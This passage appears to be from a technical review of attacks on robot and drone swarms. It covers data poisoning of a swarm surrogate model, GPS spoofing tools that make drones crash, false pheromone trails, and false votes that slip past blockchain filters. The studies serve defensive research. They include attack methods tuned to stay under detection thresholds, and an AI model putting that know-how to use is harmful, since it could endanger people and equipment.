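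Local copying slows the spread of a false score. In the replicator equation, a strategy that starts with 1% of the swarm and whose payoff appears to be 1 higher than its rival's needs about 4.6 units of time to reach half the swarm. A centralised search that adopts the strategy with the best reported score, without checking it, would adopt the same strategy in one round. But a central computer can also more easily collect many scores for the same strategy and notice an outlier.

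### Drones that copy their neighbours' reports

*Local Conformity-Based Evolutionary Game Modeling of UAV Swarm Under Byzantine Attack* (Ren, Zhao and Fang, 2026) simulates attackers in a swarm whose honest members imitate one another. Each of the 500 drones has ten neighbours in the main tests. It repeatedly checks whether something, such as a target, is present, and its sensor is wrong 10% of the time. An honest drone's strategy is either to report what it senses or to report the opposite. From time to time, it copies a neighbour's strategy, and it is somewhat more likely to copy neighbours that do well. It cannot see their strategies, so it assumes that neighbours whose reports match its own reading are truthful and that the others are reporting the opposite of what they sense. Malicious drones report the opposite on purpose.

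With one malicious drone for every two honest ones, 69% of the honest drones ended up reversing their readings. Ren and colleagues conclude that conformity amplifies the attack. A follow-up paper, *Securing Cooperative Sensing in UAV Swarms Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), shows that the same model gives 50% with no malicious drones, so the attack doesn't account for all of the 69%.

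This happens because drones misjudge each other. When two honest drones each have a 10% error rate, their readings disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), so a truthful neighbour looks like a reverser that often, and a reverser looks truthful equally often. If a share ρ of a drone's neighbours reverse their reports, the drone adopts that strategy with probability 0.18 + 0.64ρ. Starting from 0, ρ rises until it equals this probability, at ρ = 0.5. An attacker who controls a third of the swarm therefore adds 19 percentage points to a failure that the copying rule causes by itself. The follow-up paper acknowledges that this is a property of its model and not a general defect of drones that sense together.

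The follow-up also proves that more than half of honest drones end up reversing their readings whenever malicious drones reverse theirs more than half the time, however few malicious drones there are. This is because the baseline share is already 50%, so any increase produces a majority. By the paper's formula, one malicious drone per hundred honest ones, reversing every report, raises the share to only 50.9%.

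Payoffs hardly matter in these simulations. The main equation leaves them out because the model assumes that drones give them very little weight. Raising that weight to one half reduced the share of reversers only from 68.6% to 67.8%. The simulations are therefore better evidence about conformity than about false payoffs. The swarm's shape also made little difference. This does not contradict the finding that well-placed attackers spread backdoors better, because the equations have no term for the attackers' positions.

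The proposed remedy is a ground station that predicts how many honest drones have been misled and interprets the reports accordingly. It was right at least 99.9% of the time in tests where majority voting was almost always wrong. However, it puts a central decision-maker back into the system and needs fairly good estimates of how many attackers there are and how often they lie. The group's later overview, *Defending Consensus-Based Cooperative Sensing Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), leaves attackers who change tactics as an open problem.

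### PADEX and the poisoned surrogate

*Explainable AI Based Diagnosis of Poisoning Attacks in Evolutionary Swarms* (Asadi, Rădulescu and Nowé, 2025) is the study that most directly links data poisoning to evolutionary swarms. It introduces PADEX, a method for diagnosing whether someone has poisoned a model of a swarm's behaviour.

Each simulated drone chooses whether to join a coalition that has to observe points of interest. The value of a drone's view depends on its distance from the point and on whether other drones block the view. Adding drones can increase the cost without improving the result, so the best coalition is usually not the largest. The game also penalises coalitions whose members look from similar directions. Drones start with random choices and revise them according to profit, using a rule such as replicator dynamics, until the coalition is stable.

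Solving the game this way is slow, so Asadi and colleagues solved it for 10,000 random starting arrangements and trained a faster surrogate model on the results. The surrogate was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It predicted the best coalition from the drones' coordinates alone with about 90% accuracy.

They then poisoned the training data with false coordinates and inefficient coalitions, at levels from 10% to 40% in five-point steps. They suggest that an attacker could falsify the coordinates with a fake-GPS application on the drones. At 40% poisoning, accuracy fell from 91% to 63%, and the predicted coalitions became more costly. They did not go beyond 40% because the poisoned data would then dominate the model.

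### Shapley values as a fingerprint

A fall in accuracy does not reveal what has changed inside the model. For that, PADEX uses SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the model's inputs. It is based on Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a team's earnings fairly among its members. Each input receives the average difference it makes when added to every possible combination of the others:

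$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* inputs, and *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when only the inputs in *S* are known.

Suppose a model gives a coalition a score of 0.2 without either drone's position, 0.5 with only drone 1's, 0.3 with only drone 2's and 0.8 with both. Drone 1's position adds 0.3 if it is included first and 0.5 if it is included second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. Drone 2's position adds 0.1 or 0.3, so its value is 0.2. The two values add up to the full rise from 0.2 to 0.8. With 20 inputs there are about a million combinations, and SHAP relies on approximations for large models. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies one such approximation to the guidance system of a single drone.

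PADEX records the pattern of these values in a clean model as a fingerprint and later compares it with the pattern in the deployed model. A poisoned model might still give the coalition in the example a normal-looking score of 0.8 but change the fingerprint by attributing 0.2 to drone 1's position and 0.4 to drone 2's.

### How much poison the fingerprint reveals

Asadi and colleagues report that the effects of poisoning become identifiable above 10%, but their own statistical test does not support a threshold that low. They compared the average effects of the inputs over 100 predictions in clean and poisoned models using the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to rank higher than those in the other.

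| Poisoned share of the data | Mann–Whitney U | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,373.0 | 0.2574 |
| 30% | 968.5 | 0.0005 |
| 40% | 982.5 | 0.0007 |

At 20%, a difference this large would appear about a quarter of the time even if poisoning had no effect, so the test does not show whether the fingerprint changed. The paper gives no test results for 10%, 15% or 25%, so the lowest level with statistical support is 30%. The result for 40% is no stronger than the one for 30%, which makes it less likely that the fingerprint can be used to measure how severe an attack is.

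The U values also suggest that the test compared fewer values than it appears to. For two groups of 100 values that do not differ, U averages 5,000, and a value of 1,373 would be overwhelmingly significant. The reported figures fit two groups of 56 values, perhaps one average for each coordinate. If so, examining more predictions would make each average more precise but not add values to the test. The averages would also not be independent, because the Shapley values for a prediction must add up to a fixed total.

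A simpler check might work better. Anyone who can solve the game can solve it for 100 new arrangements and count how many the deployed model gets right. A fall from 91 correct answers to 63 would occur by chance only a few times in a million, which is stronger evidence than the fingerprint gave at the same level of poisoning. The fingerprint is more useful where nobody can work out the right answers, because SHAP needs only the inputs and the model.

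PADEX needs a clean model for comparison. If the data already contained the false coordinates when the operators recorded the fingerprint, the poisoned pattern would become the standard. The pattern may also change without an attack, for instance when the drones move to different terrain, and the experiment did not test whether PADEX can distinguish such a change from one caused by poisoning.

The larger problem for the question of decentralisation is that the drones' choices evolved from clean data. The false coordinates entered afterwards, in one surrogate model that Asadi and colleagues trained on pooled records of all the games. No drone had its own model or copied a poisoned strategy from another. A central planner that trained the same random forest on the same records would have lost the same 28 points of accuracy. To test whether evolving in a swarm makes poisoning worse, researchers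 would have to falsify the coordinates while the drones were still choosing their coalitions, and give a central planner the same false coordinates.

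## Simulations of false trails, false positions and false votes

Many swarms do not learn from data; their members follow fixed rules, such as "follow the strongest trail" or "stay near your neighbours", and act on each piece of data as it arrives. Attacks on such swarms are false data injection. In simulations, the harm often continues after the false data stops or spreads further than expected. A false trail stays on the ground, a false position can send a neighbour the wrong way round an obstacle, and a false vote changes the opinions that honest robots then pass on.

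### False trails

*Hacking the Colony* (Aswale, López and colleagues, 2022) simulated 1,024 trail-following ants for 50,000 steps, with one nest and one food source. The ants use two scents, or pheromones, which evaporate at a steady rate. An ant looking for food lays a home trail, which it can later follow back to the nest. An ant that has found food lays a food trail on its way home, and other ants follow that trail out. Every seven steps, an ant samples 32 random points nearby and heads for the one with the strongest scent.

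The attackers, called detractors, move like the other ants but lay food scent without having found any food. Honest ants cannot tell false trails from real ones. In the first version of the attack, the false trails worked for about 10,000 steps and then faded, because an ant's scent gets weaker the longer it has been laying it. Aswale and colleagues therefore restored a detractor's scent to full strength whenever it crossed the nest. False trails near the nest then drew detractors back to it, where they regained full strength and renewed the same trails. The strongest false scent soon surrounded the nest, and honest ants circled inside it.

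Honest ants lay food scent only after finding food, so they do not strengthen the false trails. But trapped ants find no food, so they lay no genuine trails to compete with the false ones.

When the false scent never evaporated, four detractors (0.39% of the colony) cut the food collected per honest ant to 5% of normal. The table shows other cases, with and without the warning scent that Aswale and colleagues proposed as a defence.

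| Detractors | Evaporation of false scent | Food per honest ant, no defence | Food per honest ant, best warning setting tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.74 | – |
| 32 (3.13%) | Normal rate | 0.14 | Over 8 |
| 128 (12.5%) | Five times normal | 0.12 | Almost 8 |
| 512 (50%) | Never | 0.02 | 0.35 |

With 32 detractors, only 13% of honest ants ever delivered any food. Nearly all of them did so in the first fifth of the run, and most were trapped when they came home.

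By the published settings, a full-strength mark takes 1,000 simulated seconds to disappear even at the normal evaporation rate, which is longer than the 800-second run. A strong false trail could therefore last until the end of the run even if the detractors stopped early. At five times the normal rate, it would last 200 seconds, so the detractors have to keep renewing it. At still faster rates, they needed to be a large share of the colony to do much harm.

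The strength of the warning scent depends on a counter called patience. An ant that follows food scent without finding food gradually loses patience and lays a stronger warning scent. Ants ignore food scent wherever the warning scent is stronger. If they have to ignore every marked spot around them, they walk roughly straight ahead, which eventually takes them out of the trap.

At its best, this defence restored a little over a third of the normal harvest. It cannot restore the full harvest, because ants have to waste time on a false trail before their warnings become strong enough. The warnings also evaporate, and they do not remove the false scent. If ants lost patience too quickly or recovered it too slowly, they also warned one another off genuine trails, and the harvest fell to between 1 and 5 units per ant. When half the colony were detractors and their scent never evaporated, the warnings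 faded too fast to overcome it.

The detractors in these tests never laid false warnings. An attacker that can copy the food scent could probably copy the warning scent too, and use it to turn ants away from a genuine trail. A central planner with a log of deliveries could notice that a heavily marked area was producing no food, but an ant in this model knows only the scent around it.

### A false position that makes another drone crash

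Drones that fly in formation react to one another's reported positions, so one drone's false position can endanger another drone. In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) shifted one simulated drone's GPS position by 5 or 10 metres and searched for cases in which a different drone crashed. They call these weaknesses swarm propagation vulnerabilities.

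The weakness comes from a conflict between avoiding obstacles and keeping formation. A typical control algorithm gives each drone one velocity towards its destination, another away from obstacles and drones that are too close, and a third towards drones that are too far away. The drone flies at the sum of the three. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead. Obstacle avoidance pushes the drone left at 2 metres per second and the formation pulls it right at 1, so it moves left at 1 and clears the obstacle. An attacker then makes a neighbour on the right appear further away. The formation's pull rises to 2, the sideways velocities cancel, and the drone flies into the obstacle.

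If the pull rose to 3, the drone would pass safely on the right. The attacker therefore has to get the timing right, because too little spoofing leaves the drone on its original side of the obstacle and too much takes it round the other side.

Protocols that make honest drones agree on what each sender reported do not help, because every drone receives the same false position. A central computer that ran the same formula on the same reports would also steer the drone into the obstacle. Yao and colleagues add that most detectors ignore position errors below 10 metres, since ordinary satellite navigation can be that far off.

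SwarmFuzzGraph and SwarmFuzzBinary automatically search for spoofing attacks that make a drone hit an obstacle. SwarmFuzzGraph draws a graph of which drones influence which. It picks an influential drone to spoof and a victim that will pass close to the obstacle, then gradually adjusts when the spoofing starts and how long it lasts to bring the victim closer to a collision. For every pair of drones, SwarmFuzzBinary compares a flight without spoofing to one with spoofing throughout. If the victim passes the obstacle on opposite sides in the two flights, some length of spoofing in between should cause a crash, and the tool finds it by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths.

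The table shows the percentage of missions in which each tool found at least one attack, out of 100 missions per setting. Swarms using the Vicsek algorithm, which prioritises formation, flew past one obstacle to a destination. Swarms using the Olfati-Saber algorithm, which prioritises avoiding collisions, explored an area with 14 obstacles.

| Tool and control algorithm | False offset | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
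|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwarmFuzzGraph, Vicsek | 5 m | 21 | 36 | 54 |
| SwarmFuzzGraph, Vicsek | 10 m | 49 | 59 | 74 |
| SwarmFuzzBinary, Vicsek | 5 m | 28 | 42 | 83 |
| SwarmFuzzBinary, Vicsek | 10 m | 49 | 65 | 94 |
| SwarmFuzzBinary, Olfati-Saber | 5 m | 61 | 87 | 97 |
| SwarmFuzzBinary, Olfati-Saber | 10 m | 75 | 99 | 100 |

SwarmFuzzGraph averaged a 48.8% success rate on Vicsek but found no attacks on Olfati-Saber. Its graph was wrong about which drones influenced each other there, and its step-by-step search tended to overshoot. SwarmFuzzBinary averaged 60.2% on Vicsek and 86.5% on Olfati-Saber, where about one second of spoofing was typically enough. A swarm may therefore still be very easy to attack even if one search tool finds no attacks on it.

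Drones using the Vicsek algorithm hit the obstacle, while those using Olfati-Saber hit each other, sometimes when one flew into another that had stopped in front of an obstacle, hemmed in by its neighbours.

These percentages are the share of missions in which a tool found an attack, not the chance that a given attack works. The attacker in this study knows the control algorithm, the route and the obstacle's position, and can rehearse in simulation. In missions with five Vicsek drones and a 10-metre offset, a simpler tool that chose the drones and timing at random found an attack in only 8% of cases, compared with 49% for each of the other two tools. Yao and colleagues altered the readings in software, with a constant offset and no wind, so the results do not show how precisely anyone could do this with real satellite signals.

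Larger swarms did worse in every row. Yao and colleagues attribute this to density, since all the swarms started within the same 50-metre range and larger ones had less room to manoeuvre. Another likely reason is that the tool needs to find only one combination of spoofed drone and separate victim that works, and a swarm of 15 has 210 combinations to try, compared with 20 in a swarm of five. The results therefore do not show that an individual drone is in more danger in a larger swarm, but they also do not support the idea of safety in numbers.

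### When one false message is enough

Yao and colleagues kept up the false position for seconds at a time. *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* (Yeke, Pant and colleagues, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security conference, showed that a few separate false messages can be enough. The study tested two collision-avoidance algorithms. ORCA calculates a new safe velocity at each step. GLAS uses a machine-learned controller that is trained before flight and does not keep learning during it.

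The search tool Raven turns a safety requirement into a formula, for example that a robot's distance from every obstacle must always exceed its radius. It simulates a mission with false positions, measures how close the robot comes to breaking the requirement, and adjusts the timing and size of the false positions until the robot breaks it. The attacks aimed to make two robots collide, make a robot hit an obstacle, herd it into a chosen area, bring it to a standstill, or delay it.

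With five false messages, Raven succeeded in all ten runs for every aim against both algorithms, except for one failed herding run against GLAS. When Yeke and colleagues reduced the number of messages, one was enough for every aim against ORCA. Against GLAS, collisions took one message and the other aims took three, probably because GLAS changes velocity more smoothly. Five random false messages caused collisions in only 10% of runs and never herded or delayed a robot.

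One false message can have a lasting effect because it changes where the robot is. In one of the paper's examples, a false position briefly makes another robot appear to be in the victim's way just as the victim reaches an obstacle, so the victim goes round the obstacle on the left instead of the right. Even if the next message is true, the victim is already on a longer route, which more than doubles its travel time. Yeke and colleagues produced a similar detour with three small real drones in a laboratory.

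Timing also affects whether an attack works. One standstill attack, planned for 6 seconds into the mission, still worked when launched at 4 or 5 seconds but failed at 7 or 8, by which time the robots had already passed the obstacle.

Yeke and colleagues found that steering a chosen robot is harder in large groups. An attack took about five false messages when the falsified robot was next to the victim and about ten when other robots stood between them. This is compatible with Yao and colleagues' finding that larger swarms are more vulnerable. Yao and colleagues' tools could be used against any robot, whereas an attacker who wants to move a particular robot has to work through more intermediaries in a larger swarm. Yeke and colleagues also ran the original version of SwarmFuzzGraph against ORCA and GLAS and found no collisions.

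Raven kept its false positions within normal satellite-navigation error and the robots' speed limits. Two standard detectors raised no alarm at their usual settings. At more sensitive settings, the better detector caught 89% of the false readings, but only 39% of its alarms were correct.

Yeke and colleagues proposed but did not test countermeasures that include smoothing out sudden changes in reported positions, planning further ahead and authenticating messages. Smoothing would probably delay a robot's response to a neighbour that really had swerved. US rules require drones to broadcast their positions, and these broadcasts are currently neither encrypted nor authenticated. Authentication would stop outsiders from forging them but, like signatures, would not help against a spoofed receiver.

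### How false votes spread

In collective perception, robots pool their opinions about surroundings that each sees only in part. The standard test uses a floor of black and white tiles. Each robot senses the tile beneath it, exchanges opinions with nearby robots, and tries to work out either which colour is more common or what share of the floor is white. The tiles could represent patches of pollution or diseased crops.

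*Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2020) simulated 20 robots on a floor that was 75% white. Up to seven always reported 0% white. Under plain averaging, one such robot increased the other robots' typical error by more than ten percentage points. A central computer that averaged all 20 readings once would have estimated 71.25% (19 × 75/20), only about four points too low.

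The lie has a larger effect in the swarm because honest robots repeat it. In this method, each robot averages its own new reading with its neighbours' latest estimates, which the liar may already have lowered. Suppose a robot hears three others each round and, on average, one in 19 of the estimates it hears comes from the liar. The honest estimate *x* then settles where

$$x = \frac{75 + 3 \times \tfrac{18}{19}\,x}{4},$$

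which gives about 65%. The robots' own readings keep it from falling further. If they stopped taking new readings and only averaged estimates, the liar would eventually pull everyone to 0%.

Strobel and colleagues also tested W-MSR, the rule that drops extreme values, with a limit of two dropped values on each side. It coped with a few robots reporting false values, but its error rose quickly when there were more than three. It failed against a single robot that kept inventing new identities (a Sybil attack), because the false identities outnumbered the values the rule could drop.

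When robots choose between two options instead of estimating a number, the result depends on the rule they use to change opinion. *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2025) compares two such rules. Under direct switching, a robot copies the opinion of a random neighbour. Under cross-inhibition, which resembles how honeybees choose a nest site, a robot that hears an opposing opinion first becomes undecided, and only undecided robots adopt a neighbour's opinion. The study treats stubborn robots and altered messages as the same kind of disturbance, since both replace a genuine neighbour's opinion with a biased one.

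Direct switching often ended in deadlock under such disturbances, while cross-inhibition reached agreement faster and under a wider range of biases. Suppose 60% of robots favour A, 40% favour B, and the options are equally good. Under direct switching, the share moving from A to B (0.6 × 0.4) equals the share moving from B to A (0.4 × 0.6), so the split does not change on average and even a small bias can hold it in place. Under cross-inhibition, equal numbers leave each side and become undecided, but they then hear A more often and mostly join it, so the majority grows until the swarm agrees. If liars have already created a majority for the wrong option, the same process can make it permanent.

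In *Developing Decentralised Resilience to Malicious Influence in Collective Perception Problem* (Wise, Hussein and El-Fiqi, 2022), 100 simulated robots decided which colour was more common while malicious robots broadcast the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by only 13 to 15 percentage points as the malicious share rose from 0% to 90%. Wise and colleagues acknowledge that the setup limited the damage, because the malicious robots all started next to one another, robots could hear only those on adjacent tiles, and the honest ones decided before the two groups had mixed much. An earlier method lost 12.2 points of accuracy with only 5% malicious robots.

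Their countermeasure adjusted how much weight a robot gave to each opinion it heard. A robot keeps a running score γ between 0 and 1 and, when it hears an opinion Ω, updates it to

$$\gamma_{\text{new}} = w\gamma + (1-w)\Omega.$$

With *w* = 0.9, a robot with a score of 0.8 that hears an opinion of 0 moves only to 0.72. Making the weight depend on how far the new opinion was from the current score did not significantly improve on a fixed weight. Wise and colleagues suggest that the running score may already protect the swarm by changing slowly. That cannot explain the 90% result, because the fixed-weight version in that test used *w* = 0, so each new opinion replaced the old score. The separation of the two groups explains that result better.

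### Filtering and expelling false voters

Strobel and colleagues defended the swarm with a blockchain, a shared record that every robot keeps a copy of. A program on the blockchain collects the robots' readings and maintains a common estimate. To submit a reading, a robot pays a deposit in tokens. If the reading is within 20 percentage points of the current estimate, the program accepts it and returns the deposit, along with a share of the deposits lost by robots whose readings were rejected. An attacker gains nothing by inventing identities, because each report still requires a deposit.

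This defence held up much better than averaging or W-MSR as the number of liars grew, and it withstood Sybil attacks. With seven liars, its mean error was still about 20 percentage points in a test where the swarm stopped as soon as its estimate settled. The swarm also took longer to agree than under plain averaging. Wise and colleagues object that an earlier version used messages 40 times larger than the simple method's and needed more computing power than most swarm robots have.

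The filter's larger weakness is that it checks new reports against an estimate that liars may already have shifted. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) exploited this in simulations for *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, using a floor that was 25% white and a filter that accepted readings within 10 percentage points of the estimate. Their "smart" liars got past the filter by always reporting about 9 points below the current estimate. If a third of accepted reports are such lies and the honest ones average 25%, the estimate settles at 20.5%, where the effects of the honest and false reports cancel out.

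A swarm can do far worse if it starts with many dishonest robots. Once the estimate falls below 15%, an honest reading of 25% is outside the accepted range, and the filter rejects honest robots instead of dishonest ones. Zakir and colleagues found that when half of the original robots were dishonest, adding honest newcomers could not correct the estimate. The attack was still an injection of false readings, but its effect persisted in the shared record.

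As an alternative, Zakir and colleagues let robots vote to expel suspects. Each robot submits a list of suspects, and the program removes any robot that appears on at least half the lists. Newcomers must contribute a number of valid readings before they can vote. Zakir and colleagues describe this as a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that governs itself through rules on a blockchain.

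The length of the probation made a large difference. In the hardest test, liars repeatedly joined a swarm of 12 honest robots, with two more arriving for every robot expelled. With a probation of one reading, liars at times made up the whole swarm, because they gained the vote early and used it to expel honest robots. With a probation of ten readings, their share peaked at 80% but fell below a third in the last 15 minutes, when no more liars arrived. The honest robots could recover while outnumbered because most of the liars could not yet vote.

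The vote also expelled honest robots. Honest voters first looked for three or more robots with nearly identical readings, which can be a sign of collusion, but honest robots' readings also become similar when the swarm is close to the right answer. In a test where half the newcomers were liars, the ten-reading probation removed almost all the smart liars and the swarm nearly doubled in size, but it lost many honest members.

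Zakir and colleagues argue that these votes are harder for an attacker to evade than a published threshold, because each robot can keep secret how it chooses suspects. Their simulations do not test this, since all honest robots used the same method. The smart liars added a little random noise so that their reports would not match exactly, but otherwise used the strategy designed to beat the old filter. Liars who spread their reports more widely might escape the search for near-identical readings, though they would then have to avoid looking like outliers.

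## Experiments with physical robot swarms

Researchers at the Université Libre de Bruxelles have tested the token-deposit defence on real robots. In the main experiment, published by Strobel and colleagues in 2023, up to 24 small wheeled robots kept a shared record and used it to block a large minority that sent false data. However, the false data was crude and the swarm's membership never changed. Later studies, mostly in simulation, relaxed these conditions and found new ways to attack the swarm.

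### Up to nine liars among 24 robots

The robots were Pi-pucks, which carry a cheap single-board computer. They performed the collective perception task from the earlier simulations, wandering over a square arena 1.9 metres wide with 1,444 black and white tiles, a quarter of them white. Once a second, each robot checked the colour beneath it, and its estimate was the share of its readings so far that were white. Robots could exchange data only within about 10 centimetres of each other.

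In different runs, none, three, six or nine of the 24 robots always reported 0% white. A malicious robot might do this, but so might one that is stuck on a black tile or has a loose floor sensor.

With nine liars, a plain average should come to (15 × 25 + 9 × 0)/24 = 15.6%, which is 9.4 percentage points too low. With the defence, the median error stayed below 2.2 points, both in five runs with real robots and in 20 simulated ones. With no liars, the median error was 0.6 points with the defence and 0.5 with the plain average, so the defence barely reduced accuracy. The robots took longer to agree as the number of liars rose, because fewer reports were usable.

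Strobel and colleagues also ran simulations, but no physical experiments, with liars that reported either 0% or 100% at random, liars that reported any random value, and new arrangements of the tiles. The errors were similar.

### How the liars run out of tokens

As in the earlier simulations, a program on a blockchain, or shared ledger, handles the reports and deposits. Robots add entries to the ledger in batches called blocks, at least 15 seconds apart. The program works as follows:

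1. It pays every robot 20 tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, so the payments become rarer and rarer.
2. A robot pays 40 tokens to submit its estimate.
3. When the program has as many estimates as there are robots, it averages them all. This is the first shared estimate.
4. In each later round, it discards estimates too far from the current shared one and averages the rest to get a new one.
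5. Robots whose estimates it accepts get their 40 tokens back, plus an equal share of the deposits that the others lost.

If 16 robots report and the program rejects three, those three lose 120 tokens in total and the other 13 gain about 9.2 each.

A liar's only income is soon the basic payments. At most 2,400 blocks are produced in ten hours, so a liar receives at most 12 payments, totalling 240 tokens, which is enough for six reports. In ten-hour simulations with six liars among 24 robots, each liar sent about five reports in the first hour and about two in the remaining nine. Honest robots reported more and more often because they received the tokens the liars lost. Bad luck can have a similar effect on honest robots. In one simulated run, two of them sent inaccurate estimates early on, lost their deposits and earned far less than the other honest robots afterwards.

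It is unclear how far a report could be from the shared estimate before the program rejected it. Strobel and colleagues give the limit as 20 percentage points, but Zakir and colleagues, who include all three researchers from the 2023 experiment, give it as 10. The table shows why 10 fits the results better, assuming each robot contributes one report to the first round.

| Liars among 24 robots | First shared estimate | Distance from a report of 0% | Distance from an honest report of 25% |
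|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.9% | 21.9 points | 3.1 points |
| 6 | 18.8% | 18.8 points | 6.3 points |
| 9 | 15.6% | 15.6 points | 9.4 points |
| 10 (not tested) | 14.6% | 14.6 points | 10.4 points |

With a limit of 20 points, the program would have kept accepting the zeros from six or nine liars, and the error would have stayed at about 6 or 9 points respectively. A limit of 10 points excludes the zeros, but with nine liars it only just accepts a typical honest report. With a tenth liar, such a report would fall outside the limit. Nine was therefore probably close to the most this filter could handle, even though the liars were well short of a majority.

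### Costs in time, storage and computing

Even simple robots have enough computing resources to run the ledger. In a trial with eight physical robots, it raised average processor use from about 5% to 31% and memory use by at most 16 percentage points. In a ten-hour simulation with 120 robots, the ledger grew to 73.6 megabytes, and each robot sent about 2 kilobytes per second. A Pi-puck has a 16-gigabyte memory card, so it could run for weeks before filling it.

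Simulations with up to 120 robots also tested whether the defence scales. A quarter of the robots gave false reports, and the arena grew with the swarm to keep the density constant. The median error stayed below 3 points at every size, and the time to reach agreement less than doubled between 8 and 120 robots. Strobel and colleagues tested physical swarms of 8, 16 and 24 robots.

When the smallest swarm, of eight robots, used the full arena, each robot had on average only about 0.25 connections at any moment, and the swarm kept splitting into groups with different versions of the ledger. When groups meet, they keep the version with the higher score, which depends on how many blocks it has and which robots signed them. The swarm still reached agreement because robots kept meeting, whereas W-MSR, the rule that drops extreme values, needs a topology that is well connected at least from time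 to time.

The more serious drawback is delay. A gap of at least 15 seconds between blocks is harmless when the floor never changes and the robots steer without consulting the ledger, but it is far too long for a drone avoiding a collision. In the simulations of false positions, about one second of spoofing was often enough to cause a crash, so the drones would have collided before the ledger recorded anything. Strobel and colleagues suggest that robots should process such time-critical data locally, but the ledger would then not protect it.

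### What the experiment took for granted

The idea began with a simulation of 20 robots in *Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2018). The robots voted on which tile colour was more common. A program on the ledger recorded the opinion each robot should hold under the voting rules, and blacklisted any robot that voted for the other colour. It never blacklisted an honest robot, and under two of the three voting rules the swarm usually did better than chance with up to nine lying robots. The third rule let a robot keep its opinion if it claimed to be more certain than the robot it was compared with, so liars that always claimed complete certainty never had to contradict their recorded opinion and stayed off the blacklist.

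The program could check whether a robot followed the rules but not whether its reports about the floor were true. The 2023 version replaced the blacklist with a comparison between reports, which depends on several assumptions.

Before each run, an ordinary computer wrote a fixed list of the active robots into the first block. The computer took no further part, but the list prevented an attacker from adding false identities.

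**The ledger depends on an honest majority.** The robots on the list take turns to sign new blocks, and with 24 robots, each may sign at most one of any 13 consecutive blocks. Thirteen colluding robots could therefore continue the ledger on their own, and 12 that refused to sign could stop it. The nine malicious robots sent false reports about the floor but maintained the ledger correctly, so the experiment tested robots that falsify data, not fully Byzantine ones.

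**Liars do not adapt.** Strobel and colleagues considered a robot that behaves well until it has plenty of tokens and then attacks the swarm. They argued that it could do little harm because it would still have to report values close to the shared estimate. But in later simulations by Zakir and colleagues, liars lowered the shared estimate by always reporting slightly less than it. One proposed remedy is for robots to submit sealed reports and reveal them only when the round closes. This would stop a liar from copying other reports in that round, but the liars in those simulations needed only the last shared estimate, which every robot can see.

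The method assumes that honest robots' readings agree. They did here because the white tiles were scattered at random, so every honest robot eventually saw about the same mixture. When Zakir and colleagues grouped the white tiles in two corners of a simulated arena, the estimates of 12 honest robots varied widely. A robot that had spent most of its time in a white corner might honestly report 40% and lose its deposit. Widening the limit would protect such robots, but it would also let liars deviate further without losing their deposits. Most real surroundings are patchier than a random floor, so this assumption is probably the most likely to fail outside a laboratory.

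### Earning tokens without doing the work

If a program rewards reports for looking typical, a robot can earn tokens by imitating a typical report. The simulations in *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* demonstrate this with 15 robots that jointly trained a small neural network to predict one another's movements. Every 100 seconds, each robot trained the shared model on its own recent data and paid 5 tokens to submit the result. In place of a central server, a program on the ledger averaged the submissions once seven had arrived.

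Without a defence, a single robot sending random parameters prevented the model from learning. The program therefore rejected any submission whose parameters differed from the shared model's by more than 0.05 on average, five times the usual difference. This worked well against random parameters, even with seven faulty robots.

It could not stop robots from slowing the training by sending back the previous shared model unchanged. The program therefore also measured how far each of the seven submissions in a round had moved from the shared model. It ranked the submission with the median distance first and penalised the two whose distances were furthest from the median. With up to three such robots, honest ones gained tokens and the others lost them. With four or more, this was no longer certain, because four could make up a majority of the seven submissions in a round.

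"Smart" robots exploited the ranking without collecting any data. They worked out how much the shared model had changed in the last round, added random changes of about the same size to the current model and submitted the result. The distance looked typical, so these robots ranked highly. They consistently earned more tokens than the honest robots, especially when there were three or more smart robots.

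The researchers point out that such robots could switch behaviour once they held most of the tokens and then manipulate the model together, but the researchers did not simulate this switch. The result shows that a robot can build a reputation without contributing anything useful, but the damage it could do with that reputation has not been measured.

Joint training also makes the ledger much larger, because every submission contains a whole model. With a model of only 2,848 parameters, the ledger reached about 100 megabytes in 83 minutes. At that rate, a 16-gigabyte card would fill in about nine days, and sooner with a larger model.

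### Agreement when a third of the robots collude

*Swarm Oracle* (Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested attackers that work together, using 12 physical Pi-puck robots. In blockchain terms, an oracle is a source of outside facts for a ledger. The robots drove around an arena with red, green and blue landmarks and had to agree on the colour of the valuable one. A tag readable only from close up marked the red landmark as valuable. Cheap cameras and uneven lighting made honest robots see noticeably different shades of red.

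The program on the ledger groups reports of similar colours and makes each group a separate proposal, instead of comparing every report with one shared estimate. Honest robots can therefore report three different colours without any of them counting as an outlier. For each proposal, robots then deposit tokens and vote on whether the landmark of that colour is valuable. The designer still has to choose how similar two colours must be to share a group. A limit that is too strict splits reports of one landmark into several proposals and delays agreement, while one that is too loose can merge two landmarks.

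The program decides on a proposal once two thirds of the required deposits are in, and the side with more than half of the deposited tokens wins. Suppose 12 robots hold equal numbers of tokens and four are attackers. The program then decides after eight robots have made their deposits. If it waited for nine, the attackers could block every decision by withholding their deposits. If it decided after six, four attackers could outvote two honest robots. With eight, the worst case is a four-to-four tie, and one honest robot that misreads the landmark can give the attackers a majority.

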